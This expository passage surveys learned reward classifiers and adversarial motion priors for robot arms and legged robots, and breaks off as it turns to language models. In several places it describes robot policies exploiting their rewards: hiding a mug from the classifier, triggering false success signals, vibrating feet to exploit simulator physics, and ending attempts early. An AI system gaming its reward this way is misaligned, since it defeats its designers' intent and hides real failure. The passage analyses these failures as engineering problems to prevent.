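A simulated robot can practise for millions of steps overnight, but a real arm has to practise in real time, and someone usually has to put objects back in place between attempts. The event-based method of Fu and colleagues needed millions of steps and, when its only input was camera images, typically around 50,000 example images. In 2019, Singh and colleagues reduced both numbers enough for a real robot to learn a task in an afternoon.

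### Eighty photographs and a few dozen questions

The robot was a Sawyer, a seven-jointed arm, and its policy received only the camera image, without joint angles or gripper position. Besides draping the cloth, the robot had to push a mug until it sat completely within a coaster and slide a book into any empty slot on a shelf.

A person supplied 80 photographs of successful outcomes for each task. While the robot practised, the system selected one image from its recent experience every 250 steps, or every 500 steps for the cloth task, and the person labelled whether it showed success.

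The system asked few questions, so the choice of image mattered. It asked about the image with the highest success score since the last question. A common rule in machine learning is to ask about the input the classifier is least sure of, because that answer should improve its accuracy the most, but the team found that this worked poorly.

Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 to an image of a mug half on the coaster and 0.97 to an image where the arm hides the mug. With $\log D$ as the reward, the first image earns −0.69 and the second −0.03, so the policy learns to hide the mug. Labelling the first image would make the classifier more accurate near its boundary, but the policy would still be rewarded for hiding the mug. Only high-scoring images can be false positives, and the policy is already moving towards them. If a high-scoring image turns out to be a real success, its label is still useful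 because successes are rare early in training.

The answers alone can train the classifier, with each "yes" added to the successes and each "no" to the failures. But a few dozen answers cover only about 0.1% of the data. Fu and colleagues use all of the policy's data as examples of failure, which mislabels the policy's successes.

The combined method keeps all the policy's images as negatives and adds an image to the positive examples whenever the person says "yes". A "no" changes nothing, since the image is already a negative. The questions therefore help only when the answer is "yes", even though the team chose the rule to catch false positives.

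A single "yes" can have a large effect. Suppose the example set holds 100 images, the robot's stored experience holds 20,000, and training draws equally from both. An image confirmed as a success appears in both sets, making up 1% of the positives and 0.005% of the negatives, so an ordinary discriminator's best score for it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.00005), or 0.995. The person's answer outweighs the automatic failure label by 200 to 1. It also adds an image of success as achieved by this policy, which the original 80 photographs may not include.

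The discriminator, borrowed from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, requires an action with every state, but a photograph has none, so the system samples one from the current policy. The learned part of the discriminator depends only on the image and serves as the policy's reward.

The table gives each trained policy's success rate over ten trials. The fixed classifier in the last column received no answers and no new negative examples during training.

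| Task | Practice | Questions | Combined method | Questions only | Policy negatives only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the mug | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping the cloth | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelving the book | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The book task also shows an advantage of a classifier over a single goal image. The photographs showed books in different slots, and the policy usually put the book in the slot nearest to where the arm started. With one goal image, it would have had to carry the book to the same slot every time.

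The fixed classifier's three zeros are strong evidence that it was not good enough in this form. The evidence for a difference between the two partial methods is much weaker, partly because ten trials are few. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time would succeed in all ten trials in about one test out of 18. The bigger problem is that Singh and colleagues report no repeated training runs on the real arm, and a second run might have gone differently.

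Their simulated experiments suggest that it could have. These experiments used only 10 example images per task and trained each method five times. Policy negatives alone solved a simulated version of mug pushing in all five runs, although they scored 0% on the real one. On door opening, each partial method succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while the combined method reached nearly 100% in all five. Training on the true binary reward mostly failed. The simulations therefore strengthen the case for combining the two sources, but the real-robot table doesn't establish which source matters more for a given task.

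A person had to be present to answer, and every new task started from nothing, with new photographs and a new classifier.

### Frozen classifiers and near misses

Five years later, Luo and colleagues got much better results from a fixed classifier. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains one for each task and gives a reward only when the task is complete. The arms learned to insert memory modules and a solid-state drive into a motherboard, plug in and clip a USB cable, assemble a shelf, fit a car dashboard, thread a timing belt over pulleys, and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip.

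All 12 policies trained with reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, though the timing belt took 6. Policies that copied the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%, and only 2% on the timing belt. The reinforcement-learning policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. The computer booted after the robot completed the whole motherboard assembly, which is evidence of success that doesn't depend on any classifier.

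The classifier was only one part of a system that relied heavily on human help. An operator first recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from the stored human data. During practice, the operator watched and took over when the robot got stuck, often at first and then less and less. (For the Jenga whip, where corrections were impractical, the team used 30 demonstrations instead.)

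In HIL-SERL, the demonstrations and corrections guide the policy towards the goal, so the classifier only has to detect when the task is complete. The policy in the cloth experiment had no other guidance, so the classifier's score had to rise as the robot approached the goal. A frozen classifier can be good enough to detect completion even if its score would be a poor guide to the rest of the task.

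The classifier still has to avoid false positives, and even a small error rate per image can add up over a whole attempt. In *PAKT*, a September 2026 system that builds its reward the same way, an attempt lasts up to 150 or 200 steps. If a classifier wrongly accepted 1% of failure images, independently at each step, the chance of at least one false success in 150 steps would be 78%. This figure is only illustrative, because real errors cluster in similar-looking images. Clustered errors are worse in one respect, because a policy can learn to find them.

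The classifier is most likely to make errors on images that look almost right. If every negative shows a memory module well away from its slot, a classifier can separate the classes perfectly by checking whether the module is near the slot, but it will then accept a module that is only halfway in. When the negatives include near misses, also called hard negatives, checking for nearness no longer separates the classes.

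With *PAKT*'s 1,500 positives, 3,000 negatives and cut-off of 0.85, this doesn't take many of them. If $n$ of the negatives show the module near the slot, a classifier that relied only on location would give all such images a score of at most

$$\frac{1500}{1500+n}.$$

This falls below the cut-off once $n$ reaches 265. A few minutes of deliberately bad insertions, making up fewer than a tenth of the negatives, would therefore be enough to make the shortcut useless as a reward. The calculation doesn't cover shortcuts that the staged failures don't expose. *PAKT*'s near misses also include modules seated deeper on one side than the other, but the paper doesn't compare its classifiers with versions trained without near misses.

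Its four tasks were inserting a peg, a memory module, a fixture and a busbar (a metal bar that carries power across a data-centre tray). The table shows success rates over 100 attempts from random starting positions. The memory-module figures average five training runs, while the others come from one run each.

| Task | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL with PAKT's controller | Full PAKT system |
|---|---|---|---|
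| Peg | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory module | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Fixture | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Busbar | 85% | 98% | 99% |

All three systems used the same kind of classifier, so PAKT's gains are not evidence for its classifier. The improvements came from the controller, which turns the policy's commands into motor forces, and the full system also let the operator guide the arm by hand. A low success rate can therefore have causes other than the reward, since a better controller raised success on busbar insertion from 85% to 98% with the same reward recipe. The comparison also gives reason for caution about HIL-SERL's perfect scores, since the same method reached 88% on memory insertion when another team ran it.

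### Why freeze the classifier?

HIL-SERL and PAKT both went back to frozen classifiers, even though the fixed classifier had failed all three of the 2019 tasks and the obvious remedy was to keep training it. Neither paper argues against continued training, so readers have to infer the reasons.

A frozen classifier is easier to work with because the team can test it before the robot moves, the reward stays the same throughout training, and a failed run is easier to diagnose. When necessary, Luo and colleagues collect more examples where the classifier errs. This does by hand some of what co-training does automatically, but with correct labels.

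Correct labels matter more when the goal is near-perfect reliability. An ordinary co-trained discriminator's scores fall to 0.5 once the policy matches the examples, so with PAKT's cut-off of 0.85, inserting the module correctly would get zero reward. Positive-unlabelled learning or human answers can reduce this problem, and a frozen classifier with human-judged labels avoids it.

Human help also replaces some of the protection that fresh negatives gave. Demonstrations and corrections keep the policy near familiar situations, training is short, and an operator who is already watching may notice if the policy is fooling the classifier. Better image processing probably helps too. The 2019 classifier was a small network trained from scratch, while PAKT's builds on a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

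These reasons apply best to a supervised arm doing one narrow task. The case for freezing is weaker without an operator or when the policy explores for weeks. Co-training is also still in use, and the reward model of Wu and colleagues, which learns from the policy's own checked attempts, did better under unfamiliar conditions when they kept updating it.

Using a separate classifier for each task has another drawback, which freezing the classifier doesn't fix. Liang and colleagues, who developed the Robometer reward model, object that most methods for learning rewards from demonstrations or goal states need new examples whenever the task changes. Spending five minutes collecting data is reasonable for a factory job that will run for months, but it's a long delay for a household robot that gets a different instruction every few minutes.

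### RoboReward: one score for many tasks

General-purpose reward models take a video and a written instruction, and score how well the robot carried out the instruction. Building one requires examples of failure from many robots, but public robot data consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million recordings, has relatively few failures to use as alternatives.

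*RoboReward* creates examples of failure and partial success by changing the instructions of successful videos or cutting the videos short. For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove, a language model might write the new instruction "put the pepper on the shelf." The video then counts as a partial success, because the robot did move the pepper. With the instruction "clean the pot," it counts as a failure. A model then checks the examples and discards those whose labels don't fit the video. Some natural failures also come from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people have scored.

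The score runs from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. The team chose five levels after testing learned rewards on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a learned progress score improved almost as quickly as those trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no score did significantly worse. Scores from 1 to 5 worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can assign them more consistently.

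The training set contains 45,072 pairs of videos and scores. The team used it to adapt the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an existing model that processes images and text. The team then measured how far the models' scores were from the correct ones on 2,831 human-checked examples whose task descriptions did not appear in training.

Training on artificial failures made the smaller model much more accurate overall. Its average error was 0.85 points with all the data, 1.08 without the shortened videos and 1.45 without either kind of artificial failure. On the RoboArena examples alone, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases. Real failures from one type of robot were thus enough for the model to judge that robot, but the artificial ones helped it judge others.

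The larger model's average error was 0.67 points, slightly better than the 0.69 of GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model from 2025 in the comparison. But on recordings from one two-armed robot, its average error was 1.39 points, enough for the model to confuse a finished task with a partly finished one.

For a real-robot test, the team started from a policy that could already do many tasks but rarely succeeded at these two. The learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves the policy's network unchanged and learns which random inputs make it produce better actions. Each run lasted 6,000 steps and used one score at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

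| Reward used in training | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, had an average error of 0.91 on the test examples. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Accuracy on recorded videos therefore gives some indication of how useful a reward will be. But the gap between RoboReward and a person was 25 percentage points on the monkey task, and two tasks with 20 trials each are too few to show how often such gaps occur.

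### Robometer: learning from comparisons

RoboReward needs a score for every training video, but failed attempts are often hard to score. For example, a robot may carry a marker most of the way to a cup and then drop it. Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, avoids this problem by also learning from pairs of videos, such as a success and the same video played partly backwards. For each pair, it only has to pick the better video.

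The model builds on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. For each frame of a video, it estimates the robot's progress and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. On a successful demonstration, the progress target rises steadily from 0 to 1.

The way the pairs are built keeps the model from using some easy shortcuts. Both videos are cut down to eight frames, so the model can't choose one because it is longer. When a pair shows two different tasks, both videos come from the same dataset half the time. Otherwise the model might learn to match instructions with familiar kitchens or camera angles instead of with what the robot does.

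The team measured how much higher the final reward was for successes than for failures in robot recordings from outside the training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.08 with progress targets alone, 0.24 after adding comparisons and 0.32 after adding failed attempts. Without the reversed videos, the gap dropped from 0.32 to 0.15. Undoing progress is a common failure in reinforcement learning, but recordings of competent demonstrators rarely show it.

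### Forty-five false successes

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a cluttered table. One task was to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to the table. The other was to put a toy corncob into a pot and then put the lid on. Both systems started with π0, a general robot policy that follows written instructions, and improved it with a version of DSRL for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

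On the bowl task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On the two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each result comes from 20 trials.

The reward models also decided when an attempt had succeeded and should end, which makes false positives especially damaging. The counts from training on the bowl task were very different:

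| Reward model | Correct success signals | False success signals |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

Only 12% of RoboReward's success signals were correct. In many of the false ones, the arm had picked up something other than the bowl. In the two-stage task, the policy often dropped the corn near the pot, RoboReward scored this as complete, and the system moved on to the lid. The final policy dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

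A run of 10,000 steps fits only about 42 attempts of the full 240 steps. If each false signal ended one attempt, these signals must have ended roughly half of RoboReward's attempts or more, which means it spent much of its practice time learning from false successes.

The comparison isn't neutral, however. Robometer's developers ran it, and they used the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model because it was the strongest competitor in their own tests of recorded videos. The larger RoboReward model had done well in the earlier robot test. RoboReward was also built to score a complete attempt once. Here it had to give rewards throughout the attempt and determine when to stop, which gave it many more chances to make a serious mistake. The two runs also produced different behaviour, so the counts for the two models come from different videos.

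Robometer can still accept failures, despite the count of zero. In a separate test, the team used it to detect failures in 100 recordings of seven tasks, and it missed 23% of the failures, averaged across tasks, and wrongly flagged 30% of the successes. That test used a different detection rule, but it is a better guide to unfamiliar tasks than one run with one bowl. *CriticHack* later found that policies can exploit Robometer's score (see the section on testing).

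RoboReward rewarded the robot for moving the wrong object, even though its training included thousands of videos with deliberately mismatched instructions. Such instructions apparently don't cover everything a policy does in a cluttered scene. Robometer's model was also trained on some of RoboReward's training data, along with far more recordings and real failures, so its better result can't be credited to comparisons alone.

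### What people still do by hand

Each system moves the manual work somewhere else. The table lists the main items that people had to supply or choose in the experiments.

| System | Reward examples for a new task | Other work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 80 success photographs and 25 to 75 answers | How often to ask |
| HIL-SERL | About 200 positive and 1,000 negative images | Choosing and cropping camera views; 20 to 30 demonstrations; corrections; a penalty for needless gripper movements |
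| PAKT | About 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images, including staged near misses | 20 demonstrations; corrections; the 0.85 cut-off; limits on the arm's movement |
| RoboReward | A written instruction | The scoring rules; a starting policy that sometimes succeeds |
| Robometer | A written instruction | The success cut-off; step penalties; time limits; putting the objects back; a capable starting policy |

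The general-purpose models take a sentence in place of example images, which saves work, but someone still has to turn their outputs into a reward that produces the right behaviour. Robometer's progress estimate lies between 0 and 1, so on its own it would reward a robot for delaying the end of the task, for example by holding the bowl just above the table until time ran out.

Liang and colleagues prevent this by subtracting 1 from the reward at every step until the model signals success. For the two-stage task, they subtract 2 per step in the first stage and 1 in the second. The reward is then between −2 and −1 before the corn is in the pot and between −1 and 0 afterwards, so moving on to the lid never lowers it.

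The same penalty gives the policy more to gain from a false success. Suppose the robot is stuck with a progress estimate of 0.3, so that each step earns −0.7. Ignoring discounting, an attempt that runs to the limit of 240 steps earns −168. If the robot picks up a cup at step 50 and the model misclassifies it as the bowl, the attempt ends with a total of about −34. The policy gets a high score for the cup and avoids 190 steps of penalties. An engineer who adds a step penalty to stop a robot from loitering should therefore check the success detector again.

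## Teaching legged and humanoid robots to move naturally

Success for a robot arm usually depends on where the object ends up, but success in walking also depends on how the robot moves. A robot can travel at exactly the right speed while shaking, stamping or dragging a leg. It is easy to write a formula that rewards speed but hard to write one that rewards a natural step, though there are plenty of recordings of people and animals walking naturally. An adversarial motion prior is a co-trained discriminator that rewards a robot for moving like these recordings. A separate, hand-written reward covers where the robot should go.

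### A task reward plus a style reward

*AMP* introduced the method for simulated characters in computer animation. The reward at each step is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_G\,r_{\text{task}} + w_S\,r_{\text{style}},$$

and the team set both weights to 0.5. The task reward might pay for moving in a given direction at a given speed. The style reward comes from a loop:

1. Cut the recorded clips into short windows, which are the positive examples. An AMP window is a pair of consecutive states $(s,s')$, a thirtieth of a second apart. It contains no actions, because motion capture records how a body moved and not the commands that moved it.
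2. Reduce each window to features of the body: the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angle and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. The features leave out the task, so the same clips can serve many tasks.
3. Run the policy and cut its motion into windows in the same way. These are the alternatives.
4. Train the discriminator's output $d$ towards 1 for recorded windows and −1 for the policy's, by minimising $\mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}[(d(s,s')-1)^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[(d(s,s')+1)^2]$ plus a gradient penalty.
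5. Convert $d$ into the clipped least-squares reward described earlier, which lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the style reward. Add the task reward, update the policy and return to step 3.

The discriminator's input features determine what counts as style. When the team left out the speeds, a character being trained to roll learned to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead.

Because the discriminator scores each window separately, the policy can string windows together in an order that no clip shows. For a task that involved hitting a target, the clips showed people either walking or punching, never both, but the policy learned to walk up to the target and punch it. This freedom makes the imitation less precise. On a backflip, the character's joints were on average 15 cm from their recorded positions, compared with 7.6 cm for a policy trained with a hand-written reward to follow the clip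 pose by pose.

A style reward can also hold a policy back if the clips lack a motion that the task needs. In one task, the character had to move at speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. With 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running as examples, the policy changed gait as the target speed rose and earned 90% of the maximum task reward. With walking clips alone, it never ran and earned 46%. When the set of clips is large and varied, the policy tends to copy a few of the behaviours and ignore the rest, which is called mode collapse.

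### Four and a half seconds of a dog

A year later, *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* moved the method from animation to a real four-legged robot, the A1. The positive examples came from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, which the team mapped onto the robot's joints. The task reward had only two terms,

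$$r_{\text{task}} = w_v\,e^{-\lVert \hat v - v\rVert} + w_\omega\,e^{-|\hat\omega-\omega|},$$

where $\hat v$ and $\hat\omega$ are the commanded velocity and turning rate, and $v$ and $\omega$ are the actual ones.

The team compared three rewards in simulation: the task reward alone, an existing hand-written reward with 13 extra terms, and a reward that replaced those terms with the discriminator. Most of the extra terms penalized things like large torques, jerky actions and collisions. The last column shows the cost of transport (mechanical power divided by weight times speed) over four commanded speeds from 0.4 to 1.6 m/s.

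| Reward | Speed when told 0.8 m/s | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.82 | 1.61 | 5.18–14.03 |
| With 13 hand-written terms | 0.88 | 1.67 | 1.37–1.54 |
| With the style reward | 0.77 | 1.52 | 0.93–1.12 |

The policy with no style reward followed the commands most accurately, by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. The simulator's inaccurate physics allowed this, but the motion could have wrecked a real robot, so the team never tried it on one. They did run the policy with the style reward on the A1. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot switched from a pace to a canter, much like animals, which change gait to save energy.

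The paper suggests that the policy learned efficient movements that the dog had evolved. That may be right, but the baseline was trained with one particular hand-written reward, which penalized torque only slightly and had no energy term. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) found a similar saving in another four-legged robot trained with animal-like motion. It attributes the saving mainly to the motion data discouraging the hopping seen in the baseline, and notes that nobody has yet measured the benefit against an explicit energy penalty.

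### A humanoid that runs 100 metres in 14 seconds

By 2026 two-legged robots could outrun human athletes in a straight line, but they ran with flailing arms and rigid torsos. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, set out to combine such speed with a human-looking gait and the ability to corner. Their robot is 1.8 metres tall with 17 motorised joints. The reference motion was 268 seconds of human motion capture, divided into standing, turning in place, walking and running.

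Each of these four skills had its own discriminator. The commanded speed and turning rate determined which skill was active, with running starting at 2 m/s. Only the active skill's discriminator scored the policy's motion, and only that discriminator trained on it. Its input was a window of four frames, less than a tenth of a second. The total reward was

$$r = 0.8\,(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{reg}})+0.2\,r_{\text{style}},$$

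where $r_{\text{reg}}$ collects penalties such as those for exceeding joint limits.

The team used Wasserstein discriminators, whose raw output $x$ is unbounded. They converted $x$ into a style reward proportional to $\exp(\tanh(0.3x))-e^{-1}$, which lies between 0 and about 2.35. Keeping the reward positive mattered because the policy learned to end its attempts early when style rewards were negative. This is the same failure attributed to the sign of the reward in earlier sections.

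Training took about 15 hours in simulation, and the policy then ran on the robot without further adjustment. On an athletics track, a version of the robot lightened from 70 to 60 kg covered 100 metres in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s. The team measured the distance with a tape and took the time from video. If 14 seconds is rounded to the nearest second, the true average lies between 6.9 and 7.4 m/s. A smaller humanoid trained the same way took 22 seconds.

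At that speed, the robot's hip and knee motors run at about 99% of their torque limits, which leaves little in reserve. In simulation, the policy recovered from every test push at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones. At still higher speeds, the gait drifts away from the human clips towards a crouch with exaggerated arm swings. None of the team's ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component, trained a policy without a style reward, so the study doesn't establish how much the discriminators contributed to the speed. It does test the effect of having all four skills share a single discriminator.

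### Why one discriminator was not enough

For this ablation, Huang and colleagues pooled the four sets of clips and trained a single discriminator on them, with each skill equally common in training. The policy still learned to stand, walk and run, but it barely turned in place. When commanded to turn at 0.6 radians per second, it turned at 0.08, while the policy trained with four discriminators reached 0.59. The single-discriminator policy kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time, compared with 33% in the human clips.

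The shared discriminator measured whether a motion resembled any of the clips, regardless of the command. A policy could therefore stand when told to turn and turn when told to stand. If both commands were equally common, its overall motion would have the same distribution as the clips, so even the best possible shared discriminator would give every window the same score. A separate discriminator for each skill compares that skill's clips only with what the policy does when told to perform that skill. Standing still on a turning command then scores badly because the turning clips contain almost no standing.

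The measured scores fit this account. The shared discriminator gave correctly executed turning a score of 1.51 and correctly executed standing between 1.44 and 1.52, so on a turning command the style reward did not favour turning over standing. Only the hand-written reward for turning rate did, by about 0.03 per step. With a dedicated turning discriminator, the advantage of turning grew to between 0.10 and 0.12.

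The hand-written term was weak because it tolerated large errors. For an error of $e$ in the turning rate, it gives a reward of $e^{-e^2/\sigma^2}-\beta|e|$. With the published constants ($\sigma=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$), a robot that ignores a command of 0.6 still receives about 42% of the maximum. Walking and running didn't collapse, because their hand-written speed terms penalized a motionless robot by about 0.08 per step.

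Turning correctly would still have earned the highest reward, even with the shared discriminator, but the policy settled into a stance that scored only 0.45, far below proper standing or turning. A policy presumably has to go through a clumsy, unstable phase before it can step around on the spot, and an advantage of 0.03 per step was too small to get it through that phase.

### Conditioning on terrain, posture or direction

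Several other 2026 systems also tell the discriminator, in some form, what situation the robot is in. They differ in what defines the situation.

In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator to judge whether a robot's motion looks natural for the terrain it is on. They recorded people crossing gaps, beams, stairs and slopes, and used the recordings to train one expert policy per terrain. They then trained a generative model on about 30 minutes of the expert policies' motion, and it produced positive examples suited to the robot's current terrain. The discriminator received a map of the ground's height along with the motion, so it could learn that outstretched arms are normal on a narrow beam but odd on a pavement.

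In simulation, the full system crossed the beam in 96.9% of attempts and went down stairs in 93.8%. Without the height map in the discriminator, these figures fell to 81.4% and 82.4%. The success rate for going up stairs hardly changed (96.5% against 96.1%), so the benefit depends heavily on the terrain. The full-size robot also crossed the terrains outside simulation. Its posture comes partly from the human recordings and partly from hand-written constraints on arm balance and body height, which the team added when training the experts for difficult terrain such as stairs and beams.

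In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use one discriminator to score getting up after a fall and another to score walking and running, and choose between them by the tilt of the robot's body. The paper gives the switching angle as about 37° from vertical, but its formula works out to about 66°. The discriminator for walking and running also receives the commanded speed as a fraction of the maximum. At 0.3, for example, 30% of its positive examples come from the running clip and 70% from the walking clip.

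Three clips were enough for a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, to get up from its front or back, walk off and then run. This is impressive for so little data, but the paper doesn't compare the policy with one trained on a single discriminator, so it doesn't show that separate discriminators were necessary. Choosing the discriminator by posture, rather than by command, also lets the policy influence which discriminator scores it, because the policy controls its own posture. The task reward therefore has to discourage lying down.

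*Humanoid Dodgeball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) teaches a humanoid to avoid flying objects. It uses four discriminators, trained on 90 clips of people dodging, with one for each direction of escape: left, right, forwards and backwards. At each step, the system works out which way the robot should move and uses the discriminator for the nearest direction.

All these designs require someone to decide in advance which differences matter. Separate discriminators suit skills with clear boundaries, though each learns from only part of the data. A single discriminator with an extra input can cover a continuous range of speeds or slopes, but it needs examples labelled with that input. Guo and colleagues call this requirement a limitation because large public motion datasets don't record the terrain.

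### Forces instead of poses

A discriminator can also fail because its features leave out important information. A shove changes a robot's momentum at once but takes longer to affect its joint angles. *ADP* therefore replaces the pose features with the velocity of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum, the forces on the feet and whether each foot is touching the ground. The team computed the positive examples by planning efficient walking and running motions for a simplified physical model of the robot, rather than taking them from people.

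In simulation, the team gave a G1 sudden pushes from four directions, each changing its speed by 3 m/s. With an ordinary adversarial motion prior, the robot stayed on its feet 73.4% of the time and took an average of 4.76 seconds to recover. With the new features, it stayed up 91.4% of the time and took 2.48 seconds. The team assigned every fall a fixed penalty time, so part of the drop in average recovery time comes from the robot falling less often. A hand-written reward for matching the same features kept the robot upright in only 14.1% of trials, which suggests that the discriminator provided something a simple distance formula could not.

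The comparison with the ordinary prior is less conclusive. Both priors learned from the same computed motions, but the paper acknowledges that the pose-based one might have done better with human motion capture. The new discriminator also received the velocity command and the robot's error in following it, so the change of features may not explain the whole difference. The tests on a real robot were demonstrations without measurements, and the method does nothing to make the joints move like a human's.

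The results also depended heavily on the window length. The robot stayed up 91.4% of the time with a window of eight steps, 49.2% with four, and 33.6% with sixteen. With four or sixteen steps, the new method would have looked much worse than the old one.

### Differences from a target motion

An animator who wants one particular vault needs more than a general resemblance to the clips. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, give the discriminator the difference $\Delta$ between the target pose at each moment and the character's actual pose. A perfect match has a difference of zero, so the zero vector is the only positive example. The discriminator maximises

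$$\log D(0)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1-D(\Delta))]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\lVert\nabla D(\Delta)\rVert^2\big],$$

and the policy's reward is $-\log(1-D(\Delta))$.

With only one positive example, the density ratio is useless by itself, because the best unrestricted discriminator would return 1 for a perfect match and 0 for everything else, whether the character was a centimetre off or had fallen over. The gradient penalty prevents this by making the score fall gradually as the error grows from zero. The team applies the penalty to the policy's samples, whereas AMP applies it to the recorded ones.

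The usual reward for following a target adds up terms for errors in quantities such as joint angles, speeds and positions, using hand-tuned weights. The new discriminator learns how to combine these errors, and can shift its emphasis to those that are still large. The table shows the average position error in metres for a simulated humanoid.

| Motion | AMP | Hand-written tracking reward | Differential discriminator |
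|---|---|---|---|
| Vault over two obstacles | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Backflip | 0.267 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Sideflip | 0.387 | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Run | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| 91 minutes of mixed motion | 0.438 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

AMP does badly here because it was not designed to stay synchronised with a particular clip. The comparison with the hand-written reward is more useful, and the results are mixed. Only the differential discriminator got the character over the obstacles. But on the sideflip, its policy learned to stand on the ground without completing the flip, and it also failed to keep a running character in the right position. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the discriminator gives too little weight to the body's overall position, because position accounts for only three numbers in a long list of differences and the gradient penalty stops the discriminator from emphasising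 them more.

This approach needs a target for every moment, so it lacks the freedom that let AMP's character combine walking with punching. But the targets don't have to come from a recording. In another simulation, the team trained a four-legged robot to walk using target values for 12 objectives, such as its speed and the tilt of its body. It walked more smoothly than a robot trained with a hand-tuned reward, but followed speed commands slightly less well.

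### The case for using motion data differently

In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) object to adversarial training on two grounds. First, the policy and discriminator optimise against each other, so the outcome is sensitive to reward scale, discriminator design and other settings. Second, the style reward influences the robot's behaviour only indirectly. A designer who dislikes the arm swing has no term to adjust, and may have to change the clips or the features and train again.

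Their alternative starts with about three hours of human motion capture. A teacher policy learns to follow the recordings pose by pose. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from the robot's own sensors and a steering command, without seeing the recording. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the student to follow arbitrary commands, including ones the recordings don't cover, while also training it to follow the human motion, which keeps the gait from drifting. The resulting policies work on two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and on the G1. On the Atlas R1, the team points to features such as coordinated arm swing and a heel-to-toe roll that were missing under the robot's standard controller.

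The adversarial papers' own results support the complaint about sensitivity. ADP's success rate fell by more than half when the window was too long, and AMP's training fluctuated badly without its gradient penalty. But HuMBLE's benchmarks compare it with a policy trained without human data, so they don't show that it beats a well-tuned adversarial prior. Following a recording can also require tuning. In the differential discriminator experiments, the hand-written tracking reward needed careful retuning when the team switched from the humanoid to a different robot. The complaint about indirect control is harder to answer, since a discriminator is useful precisely when nobody can write the reward terms that a designer might want to adjust.

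### The part that people still write

The task reward in these systems is still written by hand, and it now has more terms. In 2022, a discriminator was attractive because it could replace 13 hand-written terms and leave only two. The sprinting humanoid has four discriminators and 21 hand-written terms. The dodging humanoid has 17 hand-written terms besides its style reward, and the three that reward dodging have weights of 40, 50 and 60, compared with 10 for style.

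Some of the growth comes from requiring more of the robots. The sprinter's discriminators receive positions, speeds and foot contacts, but not motor torques, so they can't detect when a human-looking stride overloads a knee. Separate penalties on energy and torque have to discourage that. Other terms describe posture, which the discriminators were supposed to handle, such as how far the shoulders and hips may stray from their normal angles.

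Choosing the task reward can also be the hardest part. Above about 4 m/s, each stride twists the sprinting robot's torso, so its turning rate at any instant is a poor guide to where the robot is heading. Huang and colleagues replaced the usual reward for turning rate with one based on $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of travel and the intended heading. They then commanded the simulated robot to run at 6.5 m/s around a bend with a radius of 18.6 metres. With the same style discriminators, the robot ran a radius of 24.2 metres under the new reward and 146.7 metres under the old one. Only the policy trained with the new reward leaned into the bend, even though one of the hand-written terms favours a level torso.

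## Rewarding text, reasoning and music

The walking robots had two rewards, a hand-written one for the task and a learned one for style. Researchers have tried the same arrangement with language models, and have also used the discriminator's score as the only reward for the task.

### What changes when the policy writes text

A language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and its environment only appends each token to the text so far. Nothing physical has to be reset between attempts, so the policy can retry the same prompt as often as computing power allows. But picking a token is a discrete choice, so gradients can't pass back through it from the discriminator's score to the policy's weights, and the policy still needs reinforcement learning.

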